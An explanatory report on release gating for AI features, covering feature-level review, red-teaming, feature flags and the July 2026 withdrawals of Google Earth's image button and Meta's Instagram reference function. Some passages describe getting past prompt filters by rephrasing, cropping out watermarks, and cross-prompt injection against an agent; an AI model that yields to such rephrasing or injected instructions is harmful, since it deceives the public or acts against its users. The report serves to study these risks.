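# Release gating for AI features: safety review, misuse testing and withdrawal after launch

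## How an AI feature reaches the public

An AI feature is a function inside a product that runs on an AI model, such as a button in a photo editor that removes a stranger from the background or a box in a mail program that drafts a reply. Companies add these features to products that millions of people already use, so a new one can have a very large audience on its first day. A release gate is a point before launch at which named people must approve a model or feature, and can refuse. Using these gates is called release gating. A feature that is approved can still be withdrawn after launch. In July 2026 Google said it was removing an AI image tool from Google Earth, its satellite picture viewer, one day after unveiling it, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

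In a hypothetical example of the usual route to launch, a company runs a weather app with several million users. The app shows forecasts and still pictures from roadside cameras, which people check before driving to see whether a road is flooded. A product team wants to add a button called "Tomorrow on your street". The user picks a camera, types "heavy snow" or "autumn storm", and gets an AI-generated picture of the place in that weather.

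### From model to feature

The team rents an image model from another company instead of training its own, and builds the feature around it. Engineers call the rented part a model and the finished product a system, though the distinction is less clear than it sounds. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found the definitions inconsistent. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the layout that connects them), while a system adds other components, including an interface. The European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act also counts the interface as part of the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system,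 which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

For the weather app, the added parts are a button, a text box, the camera still and forecast sent to the model with the user's words, and a "system prompt" (standing instructions sent with every request). The app displays the model's picture in the same frame as the real camera stills, with the road's name and a time in the corner, and nobody at the company that trained the model has seen that frame.

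### Reviews, tests and the gate

Before renting the model out, its maker put it through a model-level review, which covers the safety of the model itself, whatever product it ends up in. The maker's testers might check whether any wording gets the model to produce sexual images of children. The weather company owes its users a feature-level review, which covers this one function, in this app, for the people who will use it. Its reviewers might check whether a driver could mistake a picture from the new button for a real camera image during a storm.

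One way to find out is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce harmful results. The name comes from war games such as the one the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). A red-teamer at the weather company might request a picture of the town's main bridge under two metres of water, crop it, and show it to a colleague who has never heard of the feature. The paper argues that most AI red-teaming tests only the model and leaves out the product and the people around it. It recommends starting when somebody first proposes the product, while it is still possible to ask whether it needs AI at all. Here that would mean asking whether an app with live road cameras should invent pictures of roads, which is a more awkward question once the feature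 works.

The team then adds safeguards, which are measures that prevent, limit or mark harmful output. A filter rejects any request with the word "flood" in it, and a stamp in the corner of each picture reads "imagined". Both are easy to get around. The phrase "the river three metres higher than usual" contains no forbidden word, and a tight screenshot leaves out the stamp. Bengio and colleagues describe both weaknesses as general, noting that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps, and can often remove watermarks. This is the case for "defence-in-depth", which combines several imperfect safeguards so that a request has to get past all of them.

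Suppose the feature must next pass a release gate, where the head of product, a lawyer and the head of safety must each sign off. The head of safety refuses to sign until the stamp runs across the middle of the picture. This delays the launch by a week.

Software companies had gates like this long before they had AI features, mainly to keep services from collapsing under their own traffic. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, an engineering chapter about the company's practice in the 2000s and early 2010s, reports up to 70 launches in some weeks, with a special team that signed off on those it judged safe. One sample question on the checklist is "Could a user potentially abuse your service?", and the remedy beside it is to limit how many requests each user can send. A launch that needed no new server programs and added less than 10% to traffic counted as low-risk and faced an almost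 trivial checklist. "Tomorrow on your street" might well have qualified, since a forged picture of a bridge puts hardly any load on a server. AI developers have since added reviews of their own, but even a strict launch process may not include a check for misuse, meaning harm or deception by the feature's own users.

### The remote switch

By the time a feature receives final approval, its code is already on millions of phones. An ordinary update delivered it weeks earlier, hidden behind a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off remotely. Hodgson (2017) explains in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* that the program contains both the old code and the new, and runs the old code if the flag is off. For a phone app, the setting can be stored in a small file on the company's server that each phone downloads from time to time. Google's engineers point out that without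 such an arrangement, removing a feature means producing a new version of the app and getting it onto every user's phone.

The setting can also differ between users, which makes staged release easy. The company opens the feature to a small group and widens access as results come in. In Hodgson's worked example, the developers of a simulation game turn on new code for their own staff, then for a random 1% of players, and compare those players' usage and revenue with those of the other 99% before going further. *Shipping features to production just got easier with new feature flags* (Chioasca, 2026) describes a current Google Cloud service that works the same way, with steps such as 1%, 5% and 50% of traffic. The weather company might begin with its employees and then add one county.

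How much a staged rollout protects anyone depends on what the early users happen to do and on what the company measures. Usage and revenue figures will not show that someone has used the feature to fake a flood, and if anything, a hoax that spreads will make the feature look successful.

An outage at Google in June 2025 shows how a staged rollout can miss a fault. The company released new code region by region from 29 May, but nothing during the rollout made the faulty part run. A policy change on 12 June did, and the software crashed in every region. The code lacked error handling and was not "feature flag protected", according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). Google did have an emergency button for that part of the system, which was ready about 25 minutes into the incident and fully applied within 40, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google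 Cloud outage*. The outage was a malfunction, not misuse, but a limited trial can miss misuse in the same way. For example, a trial among employees and one dry county in June will probably include no one with a reason to fake a flood.

Flags have two other uses that matter for review. In the company's book on software engineering, Google engineers recommend turning a flag on immediately before the press release, so that the feature does not leak, though they advise against turning it on for every user at once. This secrecy means that outsiders who might have spotted a problem see the feature only when everybody else does. A flag can also hold text as well as an on/off setting. With the service that Chioasca describes, a product manager can rewrite the system prompt of a live AI feature without changing the code. The three people who signed off on "Tomorrow on your street" approved one set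 of instructions, but by the following week users may be getting pictures made under another, and a gate that applies only to new code would not catch the change.

The same switch can be used for withdrawal, the removal of a released feature by its maker or by order of an authority. Engineers call it a rollback when the product just returns to its earlier version. The weather company turns the flag off on Tuesday morning, and by the afternoon the app shows only real camera stills again. This doesn't remove pictures that people have already saved and posted. Since the technical step can take only minutes, most of the delay in a withdrawal probably comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

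### One picture, two products

Suppose a drawing app rents the same image model, and a user types the same words and gets the same picture of the bridge under water. The picture is an illustration there, because people don't use a drawing app to check whether a bridge is passable. In the weather app, where it is framed like a camera still with a road name and a time, it is a false report that could send an ambulance on a longer route.

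Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to lure people to a harmful link or attachment. The text of a phishing email can be ordinary, with a deadline and a request to click on something. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must sit mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They would use red-teaming for early warning of what new models let attackers do, rather than to settle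 whether a model is open to misuse, because they think the answer is always yes. Their exceptions include material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

The flooded bridge example doesn't quite fit their argument. With phishing, the missing fact is the attacker's intent, which is available to neither the model nor its maker. In the weather app, much of the danger comes from the product's reputation, which the company knows well. Google gave a similar reason when it pulled back in July 2026, saying that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world" in a statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026).

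McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. They call this "downstream" safety, and use "upstream" for work on what a model can do regardless of application. A court in China made a similar distinction when it convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court found the fault in the system rather than the underlying model, because the parts around the model had drawn the material out.

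Some dangers do come from the model itself, though. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a direct reply to the essay, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts many of its points but objects to the blanket claim. He argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that deciding which requires care. Biological weapons are the strongest example for his view. If a language model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, so can every product that lets users type prompts to that model, and a weather company employs nobody who could test for this. It makes far more sense to deal with the problem once, in the model. Several developers did this in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, releasing new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop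 such weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered this in March 2024. They wrote that the information is already on the internet, that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it, and that a model that reliably refused to help would have to refuse bioengineering altogether. Their answer looks weaker after the 2025 test results. Those results did not show that a model could give dangerous help, but they could not rule it out either, which gives a developer good reason to add safeguards to a model without knowing anything about the products it will go into.

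The weather company still has to do its own review. The safety frameworks that AI developers have published concentrate on a few extreme dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks give less emphasis to harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery. A model can pass every test for the extreme dangers and still be unsuitable for use with a road camera.

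### Four questions and their evidence

Much of this sequence happens out of public view at real companies, and it raises four questions. The first is how developers decide to release a feature, and how a feature reaches the public without an effective review of the risk that later appears. Such a release is a bypass, which need not be deliberate. The second is what misuse tests should cover, the third is how fast problems surface after launch, and the fourth is who can withdraw a feature and on what evidence. Speed involves two intervals. Discovery time runs from launch to the first public demonstration of a serious problem, and decision time runs from that demonstration to the company's decision to restrict or withdraw the feature.

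Each question draws on different kinds of evidence. For the release decision, company documents set out the intended procedure, while insider accounts and interviews give glimpses of the actual one, mostly from people who had some reason to talk. For test coverage, published results of pre-launch tests show what the testers thought of trying, and probability theory helps estimate how much a clean result means when millions of people will use the feature. For speed, case reports and observation after launch supply dates, but only for problems that somebody noticed and made public. For withdrawal, companies' post-mortems (their own written accounts of what went wrong) give reasons, which may be self-serving, and the law establishes who could force a feature off the market, but not who has done so.

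## Two features withdrawn within days in July 2026

### Thirty hours in Google Earth

On Thursday 30 July 2026, Google added a "create image" button to the browser version of Google Earth. An early press report, Android Authority's *This new Google Earth feature will change how you explore the world* (2026), is time-stamped 8:30 a.m. US Eastern time, the time zone used below. The button ran Nano Banana 2, Google's image-generating model. A user zoomed in on a place, clicked the button, and typed what should change. The model redrew the on-screen view to match, often within a minute, and the user could ask for corrections.

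Horowitz (2026), the product manager who announced the feature in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested five kinds of use. A teacher could show Pompeii in 78 AD, an architect could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops, and a homeowner could see a cabin beside a lake before building it. The other two were fantasy makeovers, such as Google's campus with glass domes and flying pods, and infographics about landmarks. Horowitz also promoted the feature's realism, describing the cabin picture as photorealistic and giving a sample prompt for a "hyper-realistic" view of Pompeii.

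Google opened the feature to web users worldwide on the first day instead of staging the release. There was no waitlist or vetting, according to *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* in Deepfake Watch, a newsletter about AI fakes. Free users could make only a couple of pictures a day, and people who wanted more could pay $75 to $150 a month, according to PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone*. Deepfake Watch says there was no paid tier, perhaps meaning that nobody had to pay to begin. The daily limit does little to prevent hoaxes, because a hoax needs only one picture.

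Evan Hill, a visual forensics investigator at the Washington Post, wondered on X the same day how Google had red-teamed the idea, or whether it had, NPR reported. Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who works with public material such as satellite pictures and social media posts, then tested the feature himself. He used single-sentence prompts to generate scenes of a crowd of refugees near the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a fatal crash on an Amsterdam street and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater beside it. He told NPR that "nothing was refused." His post on X had more than 2.4 million views by the time The National (2026) reported on it.

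The post linked to a longer article about why this mattered in Google Earth in particular. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran*, van Ess wrote that investigators use Google's pictures because every one has a date. The dates let them prove when a building or a crater appeared.

Google replied on X that it took misinformation seriously, and stood by the feature. It probably posted the reply on Thursday evening in America, since NPR dates it to Thursday and the copy embedded in a British editor's PC Gamer article is dated Friday.

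By Friday many reporters were trying the tool. NPR generated images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, made images of the Eiffel Tower toppled, the Great Pyramid in a sinkhole and Russian tanks in Kyiv. The news agency AFP made images of an explosion in Paris and an Islamic State training ground in Syria. According to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026), AFP also made an image of a suspicious warehouse full of vans in Georgia, a state that Donald Trump has falsely accused of election fraud. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* reports that on Friday the tool could still generate an image of a nuclear plant in Iran.

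The pictures varied in quality. PC Gamer's editor asked for tanks on a street near home, and some came out as large as buildings. The most worrying example is probably in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Its author, who works on tracking nuclear weapons, put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and asked readers which was which. A silo seen from above is a fairly plain shape, with few details for a model to get wrong.

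Google blocked some requests. According to Deepfake Watch, BBC Verify had a request blocked but got past the block with slightly vaguer prompts. Google did not say which topics it counted as harmful, and it blocked none of the four examples van Ess published.

By 2 pm on Friday, PC Gamer had noted Google's announcement that it was "rolling back" the feature while it worked on stronger guardrails. NPR had updated its report by 2:15. The button disappeared from Google Earth. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) puts the feature's life at less than a day, but the time stamps suggest about thirty hours. Google was already replying to van Ess on Thursday, so the discovery time was at most about 15 hours. The decision time was between 14 and 30 hours.

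### What Google said in its defence

In statements on Thursday and Friday, Google said that the pictures contained an invisible watermark and never appeared in the main map for other people to see. It also said that it blocked harmful topics and that professionals who work with maps were already using the feature for "a range of useful purposes".

The point about the main map is true and matters, because nobody who opened Google Earth to look at Gaza saw van Ess's crater. Google's instructions for the feature, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, add that users could save pictures only inside their own Google Earth projects and could not download them or share them elsewhere. But Thomas and Brown of BBC Verify report in *Google withdraws new Earth AI tool after warnings over misinformation risks* that users could download the images and share them on other platforms.

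The disagreement hardly affects the outcome, because anyone can take a screenshot, and screenshots are the normal way to cite Google Earth. Deepfake Watch explains that investigators who work out where a video was filmed often finish by publishing a Google Earth screenshot beside a frame from the video. A forged screenshot therefore looks like the evidence people are used to seeing, even if the forgery is kept out of the map.

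Blocking topics was always going to be difficult because "add a nuclear power plant" has the same form as "Add a modern lakefront cabin", one of Google's own sample prompts. A planner might want a picture of the plant for a public consultation. Whether the picture is harmless depends on where the plant is and what the user later tells people, and the model has only the location. A stricter filter could have stopped bomb craters, and probably should have, but a warehouse with vans outside contains nothing to filter, and it became a potential election hoax only because AFP's reporters chose Georgia.

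Google gave no examples of the professional work. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project that verifies pictures from wars, doubted that there was much of it, and wrote on X that the main practical use appeared to be making disinformation. That seems too strong, since architects and teachers have uses for such pictures. But pictures that looked like drawings would do for most of these uses, while a forger needs one that passes for a satellite photograph.

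Google also said it had seen people sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules against misinformation and misleading activities, but Schenck notes that it gave no details. Some of those screenshots may have come from critics, who said openly that their images were fake. GeoConfirmed, however, reported seeing people use the tool to invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools. But the coverage from those two days does not identify a picture made with the button that deceived a large audience, so Google seems to have acted mainly on evidence of what its users could do with the tool.

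Some critics thought the harm had already happened. An account with nearly two million followers wrote of "catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite pictures, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, though nobody has measured that damage. Van Ess argued more specifically, in a note that Hong quotes, that an official shown a genuine photograph of an atrocity can now call it AI, as long as everyone knows the tool exists. This is a real problem, but people could already make fake satellite pictures with other tools, so it's hard to say how much the feature added to it in thirty hours.

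### Does the watermark survive a screenshot?

Sources give conflicting answers, partly because they use "watermark" for different things. The picture has a visible mark, a hidden signal in its pixels, and possibly a record in the image file.

Sources disagree about whether the pictures carried a visible mark. Google says in its instructions that every picture has one, to distinguish it from ordinary map imagery. Hong reports that the feature used only digital watermarks, so viewers would not immediately notice that a picture was AI-generated. Tech Brew's reporter, who used the tool, supports Google's account, describing a mark for Gemini, Google's AI brand, on every image. A screenshot of the whole picture would keep that mark, but Tech Brew adds that it was easy to crop out, and even an honest user might crop a picture before posting it.

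The hidden signal is SynthID, an invisible pattern that Google's models add to an image's pixels and that a detector can find. The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* says it is "designed to survive screenshots and compression". This is plausible, because a screenshot copies the pixels more or less unchanged. The European Broadcasting Union's verification newsletter, *Dispatch*, gives a more cautious assessment. It says SynthID can work on a somewhat altered picture, but heavy filters or photographing a screen can limit its usefulness.

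*Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 AFP found SynthID in a fake satellite picture from the Iran war that had spread on Instagram, Threads and X. The article doesn't specify whether AFP tested a copy from one of those sites. If it did, the signal had survived at least one upload.

The opposing evidence is weaker than it looks. Several reports mention that Hive, which sells AI detection, gave van Ess's material a 0.8% chance of being AI, but Hive was judging a screen recording of van Ess making the fake. PC Gamer points out that this recording was real, so the low score is understandable, and it does not show whether SynthID was present. Deepfake Watch reports that van Ess also ran pictures through a Google checking tool that found no SynthID, but doesn't say how the pictures had reached the tool. That is a real failure, though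 it could have several causes. A useful test would check the same Google Earth picture for SynthID before and after a screenshot, but none of these accounts describes such a test.

The National quotes a different objection from a readers' note under Google's post on X. The note said that SynthID marked only the AI-generated portions of a picture, which made up less than 25% of the area in the examples tested. If that is right, a positive result would correctly identify the crater as AI-generated but would not apply to the real street around it. The practical risk is that a user might crop out most of the marked area.

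A watermark that survives in a picture still doesn't help someone checking it on a phone if the app gives the wrong answer. Google told viewers who doubted a picture to ask the Gemini app or use Lens, its image search. Deepfake Watch reports that BBC Verify got Gemini to call its own fakes real. *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026), a blog post by the security company Malwarebytes, mentions researchers who found that Gemini could not reliably identify pictures containing SynthID watermarks.

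Malwarebytes explains that Google uses SynthID alongside C2PA, an industry standard for storing information about a picture's origin as metadata with the file. A screenshot creates a new file without that metadata. Hong's warning that screenshots would lose the original metadata is therefore correct, but it doesn't apply to SynthID, which is in the pixels. In *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, anlen and Gregory (2026) claim more broadly that within minutes people screenshot, crop, compress and repost images until nothing about their origin is left. That describes metadata and visible marks well, but it may be too pessimistic about SynthID.

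Even if SynthID worked perfectly, it would help only people who thought to check, as the Federation of American Scientists objects, and a casual reader who comes across an alarming picture won't. The warnings inside Google Earth had a similar weakness. The National found a label calling the feature experimental and a line near the text box telling users to double-check the result because AI can make mistakes. Only the person making the picture would see that line, and a forger already knows the picture is false. SynthID is more useful to fact-checkers and to Google for meeting the EU's labelling rules.

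### The warning from the Iran war

Google had good reason to expect this kind of misuse because people had already misused its images in this way. In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, the Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" views of what it called a destroyed American radar site in Qatar. Researchers found that the "after" picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, according to Chopra. A row of parked cars was in exactly the same positions as in the genuine image from the year before. Chopra puts the audience in the millions, while Deepfake Watch counts more than 950,000 views before the fact-checks. NPR adds that the forger also appeared to have used Google's AI. The base in Bahrain had been damaged, but not in the way the fake image showed.

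The picture in which AFP found SynthID came from the same war. It purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved the real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish. Chopra also mentions fakes after the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, and one of a burning airport terminal in Niger. A satellite company disproved the Niger fake with its own images. All of this was published more than four months before Google launched the button.

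anlen and Gregory work for WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video. The group had already warned in a 2024 report about AI-made evidence of military operations and wrecked infrastructure at real places. anlen and Gregory argue that Google would have heard about the danger before launch if it had seriously consulted journalists and civil society groups. They are promoting their own line of work, but the argument is convincing, given how quickly people in that field saw the problem.

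The same history gives Google a partial defence. Forgers didn't need the button in March, and anlen and Gregory accept that other tools could produce similar results. Fakes built on Google Earth may be easier to expose than others, because anyone can look up the original view and find the same parked cars. But the Bahrain fake took several manual steps, which the button reduced in July to one typed sentence. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that this streamlining would make fakes proliferate. The button also put Google's name on the tool, and van Ess told BBC Verify that a picture made there "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on".

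Someone at Google seems to have considered the risk of confusion with the real map, since the instructions gave it as the reason for the visible mark and ruled out exporting. Google may have decided that the mark, a filter and the lack of a download button were enough.

### Meta and the public Instagram accounts

Three weeks before the Google Earth launch, Meta withdrew an AI feature for a different reason. On 7 July 2026 it released Muse Image, the first image-generating model in its assistant, Meta AI. One function let users name any public Instagram account in a prompt, and the model would use that account's photos as a reference for a new picture. Someone could type a stranger's username and ask for a picture of that person on a horse or at a party.

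Meta included public accounts by default. An owner who objected had to find a setting and turn it off, and some people who looked for it on launch day could not find it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026). Opting out did not affect pictures that other users had already made. Meta's policy also said it would not notify people about content created with its AI features. If an Instagram user missed the news, strangers could have used their account to make pictures without the user ever finding out.

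Instagram users responded by posting instructions for opting out and complaints about privacy (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and broadcasters, urged its members to change their settings to protect their likenesses, which are part of how actors earn a living.

Meta removed the function on Friday 10 July, and the news was out by about 9 pm, according to the time stamp on Miller (2026), *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*. Meta said it had meant to provide a creative tool and give people control over the use of their public content, but had heard that the feature "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision and said it was unwise to offer a feature that encouraged people to make digital copies of others without consent.

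Veiga reports that Meta withdrew only the function that drew on Instagram accounts and kept Muse Image itself, though some headlines gave the impression that Meta had shut down the whole image tool. The reports don't cover what happened to the pictures that users had made during those three days.

Meta's mention of control is accurate only in the sense that the setting existed, since people can't use a setting they haven't heard of. If Meta had excluded every account until its owner opted in, it could have offered the same control and given people far less to object to. It would also have had far fewer faces to offer at launch, which may be why it included accounts by default.

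### What a search for misuse would have caught

People who used Google Earth to create bomb craters and refugee columns were using the feature for something it was not intended for, and anyone who passed the results off as real was breaking Google's rules. A tester trying to misuse the feature would probably have found the problem within a few hours, because the prompts were short and obvious. Several groups of reporters independently came up with similar ones, and most of the prompts they described worked.

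The same tester might have passed Meta's function. Red-teamers would presumably have tried to get nude pictures of real people, or a picture of a politician taking a bribe. Even if the model had refused every time, it would still have made a cheerful picture of a stranger on a horse without the stranger's permission, because Meta had built it to do that. Critics objected to this intended use, and anyone could have raised the same objection from a one-paragraph description, without running a prompt. Discovery time is therefore an awkward measure here.

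The two cases overlap somewhat. SAG-AFTRA also worried about misuse of Meta's tool, since a tool that copies anyone's face can be used to make harmful copies. Some critics of Google's feature also objected to its intended use. Pixel Envy compares the button to a dictionary publisher adding a generator of made-up words, a complaint that would apply even if every user were honest. Still, the two problems called for different review questions. Google needed to ask what a dishonest user could do with the pictures, while Meta needed to ask whether the people in them would mind. Testing Meta's feature with its users would not have reached all of those people, because some might never have opened it.

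Google suggested that its feature might return, calling the withdrawal a pause and promising stronger guardrails, while Meta said only that its function was "no longer available". A week after the Google Earth withdrawal, Google did not immediately respond when Hong asked whether the feature would return. It is unclear from these responses whether either feature was back by December 2026.

Neither company has said publicly which reviews its feature went through, what they found or who approved it. No one has publicly answered Hill's question about red-teaming. Google describes its review process in general terms, but neither its statements about the button nor Meta's statement about Instagram mentions a review. Malwarebytes quotes a commenter who was certain that someone on Google's team had raised the concern, but this is only a reasonable guess. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers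 missed the danger, saw it and trusted the watermark, or objected and were overruled.

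## What companies say about their release decisions

Google and Meta have not discussed the reviews of the Earth button or the Instagram function, but both publish general accounts of how they release AI, as do Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some are annual reports for customers and the press, and others are required by law. The main things to look for are who must approve a launch and whether they can say no.

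### Google

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published five months before the Earth button came out, describes separate release processes for models and applications. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications, the products and features built on those models, go through "launch infrastructure" (presumably the internal software where teams register a launch), central risk reviews by experts, and their own launch forums. A button in Google Earth would count as an application. Google says its AI launches undergo expert review, so planning a launch seems to be enough to trigger one.

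Google writes that the DeepMind forum "approves" models, but says only that applications are "reviewed". The different verbs could be just a stylistic choice. But Google also says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire for AI developers, that the results of testing an application help "inform launch decisions". This suggests that somebody other than the testers makes the decision, quite possibly the head of the product. In its description of the forums, Google doesn't name any members or explain what happens if a reviewer objects and the product team wants to go ahead.

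The AGI Futures Council, which sits above the forums, consists of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises on long-term risks and opportunities, so it is unlikely to discuss small product features such as a map button.

Google's rules for severe risks would not have caught the button either. Its Frontier Safety Framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and in 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google defines this as a model's ability to manipulate the people who interact with it directly, with misuse causing harm at a severe scale. That excludes people who are deceived by a fake satellite picture of a bomb crater but never use the model themselves. Catching the problem therefore depended on the application reviews, for which Google lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and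 medical information among its key areas. The list isn't complete, since Google also has rules against misinformation, but it gives some idea of what reviewers focus on.

In 2025 Google called gradual release "a critical risk mitigation" and described it as testing internally, then releasing to trusted testers outside the company, then opening to a small portion of users. When it released the Earth button in July, Google evidently skipped the last step. It may have taken the first two, since it said map professionals were already using the feature. Google had described its general approach and hadn't promised to follow it for every feature, but an outsider who read the 2025 answers would have expected a slower release.

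### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two kinds of review before release, both covering models, the platforms that developers build on, and finished features. One is for generative AI in general. An employee answers a few factual questions about the planned release, and software uses the answers to choose requirements that fit the release's apparent risk. Microsoft had nearly 2,500 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

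Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the other programme, Sensitive Uses, which handles higher-stakes cases. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include systems that decide who gets healthcare first and cameras in public places that could restrict the right to assemble. The programme took more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Nearly 30% of the 450 were custom projects, which leaves perhaps 320 that could have been products or features for a wider market.

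Over about 250 working days a year, 2,500 cases comes to ten a day, plus nearly two Sensitive Uses cases, though some products may appear in both counts. This rate doesn't show how thorough the reviews are, and Microsoft gives no headcount beside the figure. With 20 full-time reviewers, the average case would get two working days of one person's time, and with 200 it would get about a month. Even that average would mislead, because the questionnaire is meant to direct less attention to easy cases than to hard ones. For example, reviewing a button that shortens emails might take an hour, while reviewing a medical assistant might take half a year.

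At this rate, Microsoft's Responsible AI Council can't be approving features one by one. The council, a group of senior executives led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, holds quarterly oversight meetings, and more than 600 cases would accumulate between meetings. Microsoft's central red team can't have tested most of these features either, since it counted only "more than 100" operations in 2025.

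Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes who red-teams the company's AI products. A central team, independent of the product teams, tests whatever Microsoft has designated as high-risk. Other products generally get their manual red-teaming from the teams that develop them, and somebody checks the results as part of a "launch readiness assessment". So for most features, the people who test for misuse also built the feature. They know it better than anyone, but they have probably spent little time thinking about how to misuse it.

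It is also unclear what Microsoft counts as a review. Early in its 2026 report, Microsoft says it "conducted pre-release reviews" for nearly 2,500 features or products. The chapter on release describes the same number as cases "submitted to receive guidance from experts", which teams may or may not have to follow before launching. Microsoft does not break the figures down by outcome, so readers cannot tell from them how many features, if any, reviewers refused.

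The first answers to an AI questionnaire determine how closely anyone examines a feature afterwards, so a risky feature could get too little scrutiny, as it could under Google's older launch checklist. If a Microsoft employee had wanted to launch the Earth button, the mention of misuse in the Sensitive Uses criteria would have helped to flag it, but a fake crater doesn't change anyone's legal status or directly injure anyone. There is a reasonable human rights argument, since forged evidence of atrocities makes it easier to dismiss real evidence, but an employee with a launch date might not think of it. Meta's Instagram function would probably have been flagged more readily, because making pictures of people without asking them is much closer to an ordinary idea of a rights problem.

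### What Microsoft's reviews changed

One case study in the 2026 report covers Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings on a user's behalf. It qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because of what it could do unsupervised. Reviewers' concerns included "cross-prompt injection", in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent obeys them. The team tested for this and made the agent flag suspected attempts. The team also required users to approve any action that sends or changes something, unless they had given permission in their original instructions. Cowork went to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June.

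Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own records, went through the same programme. The reviewers and the product team were concerned that it might rely on poor sources or answer without the necessary facts. For example, a user might ask about a sore calf and not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team made the assistant ask follow-up questions and had more than 250 clinicians evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States, the same kind of people it had studied in its research.

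MAI-Image-1's developers first tested the image model without filters, and it produced some harmful pictures, as they expected. They then added filters, tested them against their own hostile prompts and a public benchmark, and finished with a separate check on child safety. In that check, they found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" can produce pictures of children even though it doesn't ask for them, which is a risk in some scenes. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some innocent pictures.

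These reviews seem to have been useful. For example, nobody would find the trampoline problem by typing in obviously bad requests. But the key risks that the developers set out to find in the image model were explicit violence, nudity and danger to children, not deception. A convincing AI-made aerial view of a nuclear plant falls outside those risks, so whoever reviewed the product would have had to catch it. Microsoft says that it applied further safeguards when it put its image models into products, and that it is preparing to mark AI-made content across its products.

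Microsoft also chose the examples, all of which are products that launched. A company is unlikely to include a story in its annual report where the review stopped a popular project or missed something. "Assessment teams" are responsible for the checks at each stage, but the case studies don't identify who on those teams gives final approval. For its most capable models, Microsoft makes a firm promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a severe risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, but its description of feature reviews includes no equivalent promise.

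### OpenAI and the threshold of fifty deaths

OpenAI's main public rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* dated May 2026, are meant to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and they apply to the company's most capable models. The framework covers severe risks, including a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These risks fall into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons (such as biological and chemical ones), harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of a model.

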